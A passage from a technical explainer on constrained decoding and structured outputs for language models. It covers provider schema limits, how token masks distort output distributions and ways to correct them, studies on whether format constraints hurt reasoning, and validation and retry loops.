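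These gaps include some of the rules that models break most. Nearly a quarter of the failures in Verma's tests were texts or lists outside their length limits. Anthropic doesn't support length limits on strings, and it excludes the obvious workaround, complex patterns with large ranges. Its mask would therefore probably not prevent Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers of slightly more than 400 characters.

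OpenAI requires every field to be present, so a developer who wants an optional field has to allow `null` as its value. OpenAI also limits each schema to 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting. Google may reject schemas that are very large or deeply nested.

Developers who run open-weight models have more choice. vLLM is open-source software for running models on servers, and vLLM's *Structured outputs* lists five kinds of constraint:

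- a fixed list of answers
- a pattern
- a JSON schema
- a context-free grammar
- a structural tag, which constrains only the marked parts of an output

MLC introduced structural tags in XGrammar-2 for models that mix reasoning, ordinary text and tool calls. The model writes freely until it produces a marker that opens a tool call. The mask then enforces the tool's schema until the call closes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes this kind of arrangement for a recent open-weight model, with XGrammar computing the masks. Anthropic also leaves its models' reasoning unconstrained and applies the grammar only to the final response.

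### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers only outputs that end with the end token. If generation reaches the token limit first, the user gets only the beginning of a valid output, such as an order that breaks off after `"qty":3`. The services report the token limit as the reason for stopping, and Anthropic advises retrying with a higher limit.

Refusals are another exception, because a model may decline a request for safety reasons and the refusal doesn't have to follow the schema. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. Anthropic marks them with a special stop reason but returns the same status code as for a successful request, so a program that checks only the status code can process a refusal as a record. Anthropic also warns that a schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

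One exception is capitalization, which Anthropic doesn't guarantee in values that a schema restricts to a list. If the schema allows "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3". The response finishes normally, without a warning, but a strict validator will reject it.

Server software may also fail to apply a mask that a developer expects. NVIDIA's *Structural tag*, part of the documentation for its Dynamo server software, explains that some model formats don't support structural tags. Dynamo still accepts requests for those formats, but makes tool calls on a best-effort basis. Support can also depend on the software version. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* says the cloud company maintained a modified copy of vLLM so that every tool call from Kimi and DeepSeek models would match its schema. Version 0.31 of vLLM removed the need for that copy with the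 newer models.

A validator is therefore worth running even on constrained outputs. It takes little time and catches cut-off records, wrong capital letters and errors from masks that the server never applied.

### Choosing from a list

A mask can enforce more than a fixed schema if the developer puts more information into the grammar. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 listed values in a schema, so a shop with no more than 1,000 products could list every product code. The mask would then block codes that don't exist, and every finished record would pass the catalogue test. Other software can handle larger lists. One grammar in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* restricted names to 2.7 million entries from the Wikidata database.

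The same paper builds new grammars for individual inputs. For the shop, a program could collect the thirteen-digit numbers in a customer's email and allow only those as product codes. The model could still choose the wrong one if the email contained several, but it couldn't miscopy a digit.

Some models, such as Jev, select answers instead of writing text token by token. TypeSafe AI released Jev in early access on September 15, 2026, as AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) reports. A developer sends data and a set of questions, and Jev picks from the named options or gives a score, so it can't produce a broken record. Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, gives response times of about 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with a couple of seconds for ordinary language models.

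Goedecke argues that an ordinary model could reach most of this speed. The software would write the start of the record, up to `"choice": "`, and let the model generate one token from the allowed options. Jev can't work through a problem in writing before it answers, so Goedecke expects it to remain weaker than models that can.

Jev's developers describe it as immune to hallucinations. Goedecke objects that it can still choose "red" when asked for the colour of the sky. Similarly, a model that picks from a shop's catalogue can return the code for black pens when a customer asks for blue ones.

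## What does constrained decoding do to the content of the answer?

A mask guarantees that every finished output is valid, but it can change which valid output the model produces. Blocking a token redistributes its probability among the allowed tokens, regardless of what the model is likely to write after each of them. The model can then start an output whose only valid ending is one it would almost never have written without the mask.

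### How a mask changes the odds

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a grammar for strings of five binary digits that accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a model that writes exactly five digits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. Each of the 32 strings then has a probability of 1/32, and 17 are valid. Generating strings without a mask and discarding the invalid ones would produce each valid string with a probability of 1/17, or 5.9%.

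With a mask, the probability of 00000 rises to 1/2. The mask allows both digits at the first step, so the model still writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask blocks 1 at every later step, so the output has to be 00000. The other 16 valid strings, which all start with 1, have probability 1/32 each.

Park and colleagues also saw the effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a binary string that ends in 1, and about 90% of its strings did. When they enforced the five-digit grammar, only about 30% ended in 1, because every string that began with 0 had to become 00000.

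A list of permitted values can cause the same trouble. Suppose a shop's schema has a colour field that allows only "green" and "dark blue". A customer asks for dark green pens, and the shop lists its only green pen as "green". The prompt doesn't include the list. The model starts the value with "dark" 80% of the time and with "green" 20% of the time. After "dark", it gives "green" a probability of 0.99 and "blue" a probability of 0.01. With these invented figures, the outputs are:

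| Colour in the record | Model alone | With a mask | Model alone, invalid outputs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dark green" (invalid) | 79.2% | 0% | 0% |
| "green" (right) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 96.2% |
| "dark blue" (wrong) | 0.8% | 80.0% | 3.8% |

The mask allows "dark" because "dark blue" is a valid value. It then blocks the only continuation that the model was likely to choose.

### The exact correction

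The last column of the table shows the model's distribution restricted to valid outputs, with the probability of each valid output divided by 1 − ε. This is the improved model q′ from the discussion of training loss.

To generate from q′ one token at a time, the software needs an additional quantity. Let c(s) be the probability that the model, left alone, will turn the partial output s into a valid one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token t, given that the finished output is valid, is:

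```
q′(t | s) = q(t | s) · c(s + t) / c(s)
```

Since c(s) is the same for every candidate token, the rule is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would finish validly after that token, then rescale the results to sum to one. An ordinary mask replaces this chance with 1 for every allowed token and 0 for every blocked one.

In the five-digit example, if the first digit is 0, the output is valid only if the next four digits are also 0, which has a probability of 1/16. If the first digit is 1, the output is always valid. The corrected weights are therefore 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 for 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 1/17 and 16/17, and the later digits need no further correction.

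Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that a mask is exact only if this chance is the same for all the tokens it allows. This condition nearly holds inside a free-text field, where almost anything the model writes can lead to a valid record. It fails when an early token rules out the most likely continuations, as "dark" does.

Nie and colleagues measure the distortion by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. In the five-digit example, it is 0.44. For the model Qwen3 8B, they found values from 0.17 to 0.68 on some tiny JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, and 0.996, close to the maximum of 1, on strings of 16 balanced brackets. The bracket case is extreme because the model alone would write a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. The probabilities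 it gives to the few valid strings may carry little information about which one is best.

### What a mask can't make worse

Masking only scales up the probabilities of the tokens it allows, so an output that is both valid and correct is at least as likely with the mask as without it. This holds for ordinary sampling and greedy decoding, as long as the prompt stays the same and the mask allows everything the validator accepts. In the colour example, the model writes "green" 20% of the time with or without the mask.

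The mask changes the kind of error. Without it, most records contain "dark green", which a validator rejects, so the shop can try again or ask a person. With it, most contain "dark blue", which the validator accepts, so the customer gets the wrong pens.

The distortion also has an upper limit. Each valid output keeps at least its original probability q(x), which equals (1 − ε) · q′(x), so the total variation between the masked distribution and q′ can't exceed ε. GPT-5.6 Sol broke Verma's schema in 3.5% of attempts, so an exact mask would move at most about 3.5% of the probability. If nearly all of a model's outputs are invalid, ε is close to 1 and the limit allows almost any distortion.

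So if enforcement seems to produce fewer correct answers in a study, either the researchers also counted correct answers in an invalid form, or something other than the mask changed.

### Approximating the correction

Finding c is difficult. Nie and colleagues prove that calculating it exactly for context-free grammars in general is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult search problem, even for a model that ignores context when it picks a token. When a format has few valid strings, software can add up their probabilities. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON formats with up to 2,000 strings, and the distortion disappeared. A version that saves computation by looking only one token ahead reduced the distortion on bracket strings by just 14%, and it could make the results for JSON worse.

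Rejection sampling avoids the calculation. The software generates outputs without a mask and keeps the first valid one, which follows q′ exactly. This takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average, which is 1.01 when 1% of outputs are invalid, 4.8 in the colour example, and 1,000 when 99.9% are invalid.

Park and colleagues propose a method called ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), which learns from its own outputs:

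1. Start as an ordinary mask does, with c = 1 for every allowed token.
2. Generate an output and record how much probability the mask blocked at each step.
3. Work backwards through the output and lower the estimate of c for each partial output along the way.
4. Use the new estimates for the next output.

If the first output in the five-digit example is 00000, the software records that the mask blocked half the probability at each of four steps. It then lowers its estimate of the chance that a string starting with 0 is valid to 1/16, and all later outputs have exactly the right probabilities. If the first output starts with 1, the mask blocks nothing, and the estimate for strings starting with 0 stays the same.

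Park and colleagues prove that the estimates eventually become exact, but this can take a very long time. They generated 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems with Mistral 7B, and on some problems the distribution had barely improved by the end. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can exclude an error only after running into it, so it slows down when there are many ways to break the format. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls the method impractical for this reason.

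A better match with the model's distribution also didn't reliably produce better answers. On one programming problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and the plain mask only 12 times. On another, the counts were 69 for ASAp and 363 for the mask. The two methods solved almost the same set of problems. The correction can help only if the model already assigns a reasonably high probability to the right answer.

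Sequential Monte Carlo is an older statistical method that generates several outputs, called particles, side by side. At each step, the software multiplies each particle's weight by the share of probability that the mask left in place. In the five-digit example, a particle that starts with 0 loses half its weight at each of the next four steps, which again gives a factor of 1/16. Occasionally, the software copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. With enough particles, the results approach q′.

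Using ten particles requires about ten times as much generation as producing one output, and it doesn't always improve the result. Tuccio and colleagues tried ten particles with a 1-billion-parameter model, and also weighted the particles by how faithful they were to the source text. For translation into written sign-language notation, this scored 0.236, compared with 0.339 for constrained greedy decoding. Their own model, trained by reinforcement learning under the mask, scored about 0.55 with a single greedy output. The faithfulness weights changed the target distribution, so the particle result doesn't show the effect of the correction alone.

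Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. For each grammar, they generated 1,000 outputs without a mask and labelled each valid or invalid. They then used these outputs to train a small predictor, which takes a candidate token and the parser's current state, already tracked by the masking software, and estimates the chance that the output will end up valid. Training takes at most five minutes. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate. SHIM never allows a token that the mask blocks, so the guarantee of validity remains.

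The table gives Mistral 7B's averages over 14 grammars for short logical expressions. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q′, so a lower value means less distortion.

| Method | Average divergence | Time per output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask alone | 0.165 | 2.97 seconds |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples per grammar | 0.351 | 16.62 seconds |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 seconds |
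| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 seconds |

The logistic-regression version did worse than the plain mask on 2 of the 14 grammars. It was faster on average, probably because it led to fewer long, forced endings. ASAp had little chance to converge within the limit of 100 samples, so the comparison is better evidence of how much computation it needs than of the accuracy it could eventually reach. In a small test on four database queries, SHIM with logistic regression was closer to q′ than the mask was on three. On the full grammar for such queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output. Özgü and colleagues report only the distributions and the speed, so their results don't show whether SHIM's outputs are also more often correct.

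### Does a required format weaken reasoning?

Developers usually care less about the exact distribution than about whether the answers get worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, started a long argument by reporting that they do. They gave models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B three reasoning tasks:

- GSM8K, a set of school maths problems
- joining the last letters of several names
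- keeping track of objects that people swap

The models answered in free text or in JSON, XML or YAML, under format rules of varying strictness. Scores on the reasoning tasks generally fell as the rules tightened, but on classification tasks the rules often helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did much better at choosing among 49 diseases when JSON mode was on.

The order of the fields explains part of the loss. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response to the last-letter task put the answer before the reasoning. Because the model writes from left to right, reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it.

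Most of these tests used JSON mode or written instructions. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer setting, which enforces a full schema, and here the losses were much smaller:

| Task | Free text | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Swapped objects | 82.9% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

Scores also changed by several points when the researchers reworded the prompt, so the differences between free text and the enforced schema are uncertain.

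The main reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, came from .txt, a company that sells structured generation. Kurt objects that the prompts for free text and for JSON were not equivalent. One JSON prompt for Llama 3 told the model to use "the tool" but didn't name a tool, give a schema or mention JSON. Tam and colleagues also used a second language model to find the answers in free-text responses. For one set of Llama 3 responses, matching a simple pattern based on the requested wording gave a score of 35%, and using the second model raised it to 57%. The free-text scores therefore included many answers in a form that ordinary software would have missed.

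Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. With the structure enforced, scores rose from 77% to 78% on school maths, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on swapped objects. The gain on last letters is only six of 150 questions, so the results are stronger evidence that enforcement did no harm than that it helped. Kurt's employer also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

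An independent rerun supports much of this reply. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found that Google's programming tools sorted a schema's fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Renaming the answer field "solution" put the reasoning first, as intended. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash when Castillo's prompts included no worked examples.

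| Task | Tam and colleagues: free text | Tam and colleagues: enforced schema | Castillo: free text | Castillo: enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 89.3% | 47.8% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Last letters | 65.5% | 0.7% | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| Swapped objects | 58.2% | – | 97.2% | 86.2% |

With the fields in the right order, the losses on the first two tasks nearly vanished. The loss on swapped objects persisted and was still about 8 points when the prompt included three examples. Gemini scored 92.3% when Castillo put the schema in the prompt instead of the settings, so JSON itself wasn't the cause. Either the enforcement or the absence of the schema from the prompt could explain the remaining loss. The missing schema could matter because, as in the colour example, a model that has seen the permitted values is less likely to start a value it can't finish.

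### Copying values and working them out

Recent studies of small models reached seemingly contradictory results on different kinds of tasks. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five models 14 tasks, such as filling in a record from a receipt or a business card. Most tasks required the model to copy or arrange information from the prompt. The table compares ordinary greedy decoding with greedy decoding under a mask from XGrammar.

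| Model | Valid without mask | Valid with mask | Content accuracy without mask | Content accuracy with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With so few tasks, a single failure changes a model's validity by 7 percentage points, but the cause of some gains is clear. On the receipt task, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini had the right price but wrote it as a string, `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`, where the schema required a number. When the mask blocked the quotation mark, both models wrote the correct number, and their score on that task went from 0 to 1.

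Constrained decoding left one failure unchanged. A task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email, but Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search. The schema accepted a list of one or more calls, so the mask didn't block this output. A stricter schema could have forced a second call, but it couldn't have made the call's content sensible. The result might have resembled that of Llama 3.2 1B, which produced both calls and got full marks even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

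The small enforcement test in the Structured Output Benchmark, where models also extracted values from a source, found similarly little harm.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on tasks that need some working out, including arithmetic, logic and keeping track of objects. Each model answered 1,000 problems in several formats. One used a prompt requesting JSON, and another enforced a schema with room only for the final answer.

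| Measure | JSON requested in the prompt | Answer-only schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output is valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is right, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is right and output is valid | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output is valid and answer is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The second row shows a large loss and the third row almost none, because without enforcement many of the right answers were in outputs that a strict program would have rejected. In the arithmetic problems, 32.2% of the prompt-only answers were right, but only 3.3% were both right and in valid JSON. Enforcement raised the share that was both to 5.3%. Ray suggests that small models need space for intermediate steps, and an answer-only schema leaves none. Enforcement here would lose many right answers for a developer whose software can extract them from loose text, but few for one whose software accepts only valid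 records.

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a validator, because wrong answers in valid records rose from about half of all outputs to nearly nine tenths. Results varied by model. Enforcement raised the accuracy of SmolLM2 1.7B because the model wrote such poor JSON without enforcement.

### Losses too large for the mask to explain

In Ray's calendar task, Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a JSON object with the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. When only the prompt asked for this format, all 200 outputs were valid and 91.5% were right. When the server enforced the schema, all 200 were still valid, but only 48.0% were right. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the object gave a duration of 180 minutes.

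Ray attributes the loss to the enforced schema, but an exact mask can't have this effect by itself. If 200 out of 200 outputs are valid, the model probably gives invalid outputs less than 1.5% of the probability, so the mask should have had almost nothing to block. Every valid, correct output should have stayed at least as likely as before. The object-tracking result in the main tests is hard to explain for the same reason, since accuracy fell from 29.0% to 16.5% under enforcement even though 98.7% of the prompt-only outputs were valid.

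Something else must have differed between the two settings. The server's mask may have been narrower than the schema, for example by allowing only one order of fields or one style of spacing. The prompts may have differed, or the software may have had a fault. Of the 104 wrong objects, 102 had only the duration wrong, which looks more like a problem with one field than a general loss of ability. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when a different server program applied the same schema, which suggests that the software matters. Both settings scored perfectly on validity, so a developer who checked only validity would have missed the errors.

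Matveev (2026) reports a similarly puzzling result in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, which compares JSON with the compact notation TOON. Matveev had 21 models write four records, ten times each, at temperature zero. Hermes 4 405B got 92.5% right at the first attempt with plain JSON, but only 35.0% with the provider's JSON mode switched on. Matveev concludes that strict grammars can push strong models into poor choices.

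The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The setting enforced JSON syntax but no schema, and ten runs of the same four prompts at temperature zero provide much less evidence than 40 independent tests. A smaller Hermes model also lost 37.5 points and a Nemotron model lost 25, but most of the others changed by 10 points or less. Qwen3 235B scored 100% in both settings and used the same number of tokens, as expected if the mask never had to block anything. One weak model, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, rose from 0% to 75%.

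Averaged over all models and records, first-attempt accuracy was 71.3% with plain JSON and 70.3% with JSON mode. After up to three rounds of repair, accuracy rose to 77.6% with plain JSON and 81.7% with JSON mode, where Hermes 4 405B reached 100%. Hermes may normally add something outside the JSON, such as a code fence, which the mask would block. That could explain its low first-attempt accuracy, but Matveev doesn't report whether this happened. For TOON, first-attempt accuracy was high for simple tables (90.5%) but zero for two of the four records.

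### Reason first, constrain afterwards

If the harm comes from cutting off the model's reasoning, one remedy is to let the model reason before the mask applies. A schema can do this by putting a reasoning field before the answer. In a smaller test with four models, Ray found that adding this field raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%. Letting the model solve the problem in free text and then putting the answer into the required format raised accuracy to 40.7%, with every output valid. When JSON was requested only in the prompt, 24.5% of outputs were both valid and correct. The test had only 20 problems of each type per model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

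*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoding method that lets the model reason freely until it writes certain trigger tokens, then applies the mask from that point on. CRANE, an earlier method, also alternates between free reasoning and constrained answers. Anthropic similarly constrains only the final response.

In draft-conditioned decoding, the model first writes a complete draft without a mask, then produces the constrained output with the draft in its context. Chavan suggests this for the missing function call, because an unconstrained draft might include both calls. Chavan didn't test the idea, and it wouldn't help if the model also left the second call out of its draft.

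Reasoning before answering can also reduce the distortion. Once a model has written that the customer wants the pen listed as "green", it will give that value nearly all the probability, so the mask will block very little. But the model needs to have seen the permitted values. Otherwise its reasoning may end in "dark green", which isn't permitted, and the mask can still turn the answer into "dark blue". The extra text also takes time and tokens, which is hard to justify when the task is only to copy a price from a receipt.

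### Discarding invalid molecules

Chemistry allows a direct comparison between forbidding invalid outputs and discarding them. Chemists often write molecules as text in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is `CCO`. Some SMILES strings describe no possible molecule, for example because a ring never closes. A newer notation, SELFIES, is designed so that every string stands for a valid molecule.

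*Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models* (Skinnider, 2024) compared models trained on SMILES with models trained on SELFIES. The SMILES models wrote some invalid strings, but after these were discarded, the remaining molecules matched the training data better than the SELFIES models' output did. The SMILES models tended to give invalid strings a low probability, so discarding them also removed many of the poorer samples. In the SELFIES models, guaranteed validity biased the structure of the molecules. When Skinnider relaxed the SELFIES rules to allow invalid strings and then discarded those strings, the results improved.

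The colour example works the same way. Discarding answers that say "dark green" leaves mostly "green", whereas forbidding it during generation produces "dark blue". SELFIES isn't a token mask, and these were specialised models that wrote only molecules, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models that fill in records. Discarding invalid answers is also more practical for a chemist who wants thousands of candidate molecules, and can generate a few more with little extra computation, than for a shop that needs one record for each email. The shop has to wait for every retry, which may take a long time if the model writes "dark green" nearly every time.

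## What can be done about rules that a token mask does not enforce?

A mask built from the order schema guarantees that every finished record passes the parse test and the schema test. The schema does not cover the tests for the check digit, the total, the catalogue and the customer's email, so a finished record can still fail any of those four. The best remedy depends on why the schema leaves a rule out.

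### Four reasons why a schema leaves a rule out

| Reason | Example | What can check the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A finite-state machine could track the rule, but schema languages have no practical way to state it | The check digit in a barcode number | A few lines of code |
| No context-free grammar can express the rule | Two texts of any length must be equal, or a total must match its items | A few lines of code |
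| The answer is in outside data | The shop sells this product | A lookup |
| The rule concerns meaning | The record matches what the customer asked for | A comparison with the source, by a person or another model |

To follow the check-digit rule, software only has to track how many digits it has read and the last digit of a running sum. A machine with 122 states can do this. But JSON Schema has no keyword for arithmetic on digits, and a text pattern equivalent to the machine would be impractically long.

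Equal texts are harder because a stack returns its entries in reverse order. After reading `abc`, a machine with a stack can check that the mirror image `cba` follows. To check for a second `abc`, it would need the `a` first, but that is at the bottom of the stack. XML requires this kind of check because every closing tag must repeat the name in its opening tag. A grammar can handle a fixed list of names with one rule for each, but not arbitrary names.

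Checking an order's total sometimes means checking that two numbers match. If a customer orders one pen, the total must equal the price, so the same number must appear twice in the record. In theory, a finite-state machine can check such rules if length is limited, but it needs ten trillion states to store any 13-digit number.

These limits apply to grammars, but a mask doesn't have to come from one. Software can run any program to decide which tokens to allow, as type-constrained decoding does for TypeScript. A developer could write a mask that forces the right check digit or total, but doing so can make errors harder to find.

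### What happens when a mask enforces a check digit

To test a barcode number, software multiplies the digits by 1 and 3 in turn and adds up the results. The number is valid if the sum is a multiple of ten. The pen's code passes:

```
Digit      4   0   0   6   3   8   1   3   3   3   9   3   1
Weight     1   3   1   3   1   3   1   3   1   3   1   3   1
Product    4   0   0  18   3  24   1   9   3   9   9   9   1    Sum: 90
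```

If the model miscopies the twelfth digit as 4 and then copies the final 1 correctly, the twelfth product rises from 9 to 12 and the sum from 90 to 93, so the check catches the error.

A mask that enforces the check digit does not prevent the same mistake. After the wrong twelfth digit, the sum is 92, so the mask blocks the 1 that the model was about to copy and allows only an 8, which brings the sum to 100, a multiple of ten. The finished code, 4006381333948, passes the check-digit test, but the customer never wrote it.

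When run after generation, the check catches every single-digit error, because multiplying a digit from 1 to 9 by 1 or 3 never gives a multiple of ten. It also catches every swap of two neighbouring digits unless they differ by five. If a model miscopies one of the first twelve digits in 1 of every 1,000 codes, the check stops about 10 of 10,000 orders, but it stops none of them under the mask.

The check works because the model copies the last digit from the email separately from the other twelve. If the mask enforces the check, the digits already written determine the last one, so it gives no further information about the email. A check that relies on repeated information can detect errors only if the model can write values that disagree. A developer should therefore leave such rules out of the mask and apply them to the finished record.

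A mask that allows only codes from the shop's catalogue has a milder form of this problem. If no product code begins with the miscopied digits, the mask blocks the mistake at once. But products from one manufacturer often share their first digits, so some mistakes will produce the code of another real product. A mask that allows only the numbers in the customer's email avoids this because those numbers come from the source.

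### Computing fields and looking things up

Ordinary software can work out some fields more reliably than a model. For the total, the procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the total from the schema that the model receives.
2. Let the model write the product code, quantity and price.
3. Multiply the quantity by the price in ordinary code and add the result to the record.
4. Validate the complete record against the full schema.

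Several fields in Verma's schemas could be filled this way. One was the number of entities in a list. Another was a confidence label that depended only on a number in the same record. The label had to be "low" if the number was below 0.5, "medium" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "high" above 0.8.

A total that the customer wrote, however, can reveal a mistake. Suppose the email asks for three pens and gives a total of 7.50, but the model records a quantity of two. The computed total is then 5.00, which matches the wrong quantity. If the model also copies the customer's 7.50 into a separate field, the software can compare the two totals and find the mistake.

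Once a code passes the check-digit test, the software looks it up in the shop's current catalogue and rejects the record if the code isn't there. If it is there, the catalogue can also supply the price, so the model doesn't have to. A match doesn't show that the customer wanted this product, though comparing the catalogue's product name with the email can help. For software packages, the existence of a name is even weaker evidence that it's the right one, because anyone can register a name that models tend to invent.

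No lookup or calculation can settle the source test when the email is rambling. A second model can compare the record with the email, but its verdict can also be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' formal specifications, the language-model judges had accepted every error that proofs or a human reviewer later found. In one case, a judge pointed out a defect and then accepted it on a second reading. The customer is a better judge, so a shop can send them a confirmation with the product's name and quantity before shipping the order.

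### Validating and trying again

When a check fails, the software can ask the model for another output. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a guide to combining language models with fixed rules, describes a version of this loop:

1. Run the checks on the finished output and accept it if it passes.
2. Otherwise, send the model its faulty output with a description of the error, and ask for a new one.
3. Stop after a fixed number of tries, or as soon as the model repeats itself.
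4. Pass unsolved cases to a person or a stronger model.

If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

```
P(success within k tries) = 1 − (1 − q)^k
```

If each try succeeds with probability q = 0.7 and tries are independent, at least one of four succeeds 99.2% of the time. But tries on the same prompt are rarely independent. At temperature zero, a model gives essentially the same answer each time, so retrying an unchanged prompt achieves nothing. Sampling gives different answers, but a prompt that is hard on the first try is still hard on the fourth. Suppose half of all prompts always succeed and half always fail, so that q averages 0.5. Assuming independence, we would expect 94% of prompts to succeed within four tries, but only 50% do.

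Results from Wang and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Several models wrote formal specifications for 300 programming problems, with four separate samples per problem. The third column gives the result of applying the formula to the one-try rate.

| Model | One try | Four tries, if independent | Four tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 96.8% | 81.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 90.0% | 83.7% |
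| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 75.7% | 59.7% |

Differences in difficulty always make long outputs more reliable than a formula based on the average risk predicts, but they make retries less effective.

An error message can help because it changes the prompt. One of the models that Wang and colleagues trained solved 61.3% of problems from recent programming contests when it had 16 separate attempts, and 82.7% when it used feedback to revise its work within the same limit.

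### How much does the error message matter?

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested what feedback a validator should give a model after a failure. Two small open-weight models played 50 text adventure games. In each game, a model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game software ran it. If the plan failed, the model could try again, with at most four calls in total.

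In one game, a model generated a plan to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command was impossible. The simplest error message stated only that this command was not allowed. Other versions named the faulty command and its position, and some also listed up to 12 commands that were allowed at that point.

| Feedback after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
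|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Position and faulty command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus allowed commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, plus allowed commands, in named fields | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all the improvement came from listing the allowed commands, and it made little difference whether the list was in prose or in named fields. In a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight didn't help models that saw only the original message. A short list also leaves the model much less to search, so the gain would probably be smaller where a validator can't list the alternatives.

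In Verma's tests of data records, a simple loop that included the validator's error in every retry finished 948 of 973 three-step runs. Seven of the nine models completed every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the first try on all 475 of its steps, but it passed 240 on the second try and 451 within four tries. It needed 9.36 attempts for each completed run, compared with a minimum of three.

In all 24 steps that Haiku never completed, one field was too long on every try, but the early outputs had code fences, so the first error messages didn't include the length error. In 23 of the 24, the model received the length error just once before it ran out of tries. Across all models, 32.2% of the retry messages reported only a parsing error when the text inside the fence also broke the schema. Verma suggests removing the fence before validation, so that the first message includes the underlying error,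 but didn't test this.

An error message that reveals a valid value can cause the same problem as a mask. If the message for a miscopied product code is "the last digit should be 8", the model will probably change the last digit, and the code will pass even though it is still wrong. A message such as "This code fails its check; copy it again from the email" sends the model back to the source. Listing the allowed values is safe for a field such as a currency, where the model can compare the options with the email, but riskier when the right answer may be missing from the list.

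A loop also can't repair an error that the validator doesn't detect. In a small test with 15 programming tasks, Ray and Goyal gave their validator one visible test per task and kept the rest hidden. All of Qwen's first answers passed the visible test, so the loop never triggered a repair, even though one of the programs was wrong.

### Proofs as the strictest check

A test checks a program on one input at a time. Zhao points out that testing can show that a program is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, whereas a proof checker definitively accepts or rejects every proof. A program's formal specification consists mainly of a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. A proof shows that the program meets the postcondition for every allowed input.

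Three proof-checking systems are common in research on language models. Lean is a programming language with a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof. Dafny is a language designed for writing verified programs, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. Both translate a program and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. In each case, the model proposes a proof and the checker accepts or rejects it. The model can make any number of guesses, because a wrong one can't pass unless the checker has a fault.

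Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, describe a proof about a program that reverses the digits of a whole number. The program moves digits one at a time from a variable called `cur` to another called `res`. For 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes through these values:

```
(123, 0)  →  (12, 3)  →  (1, 32)  →  (0, 321)
```

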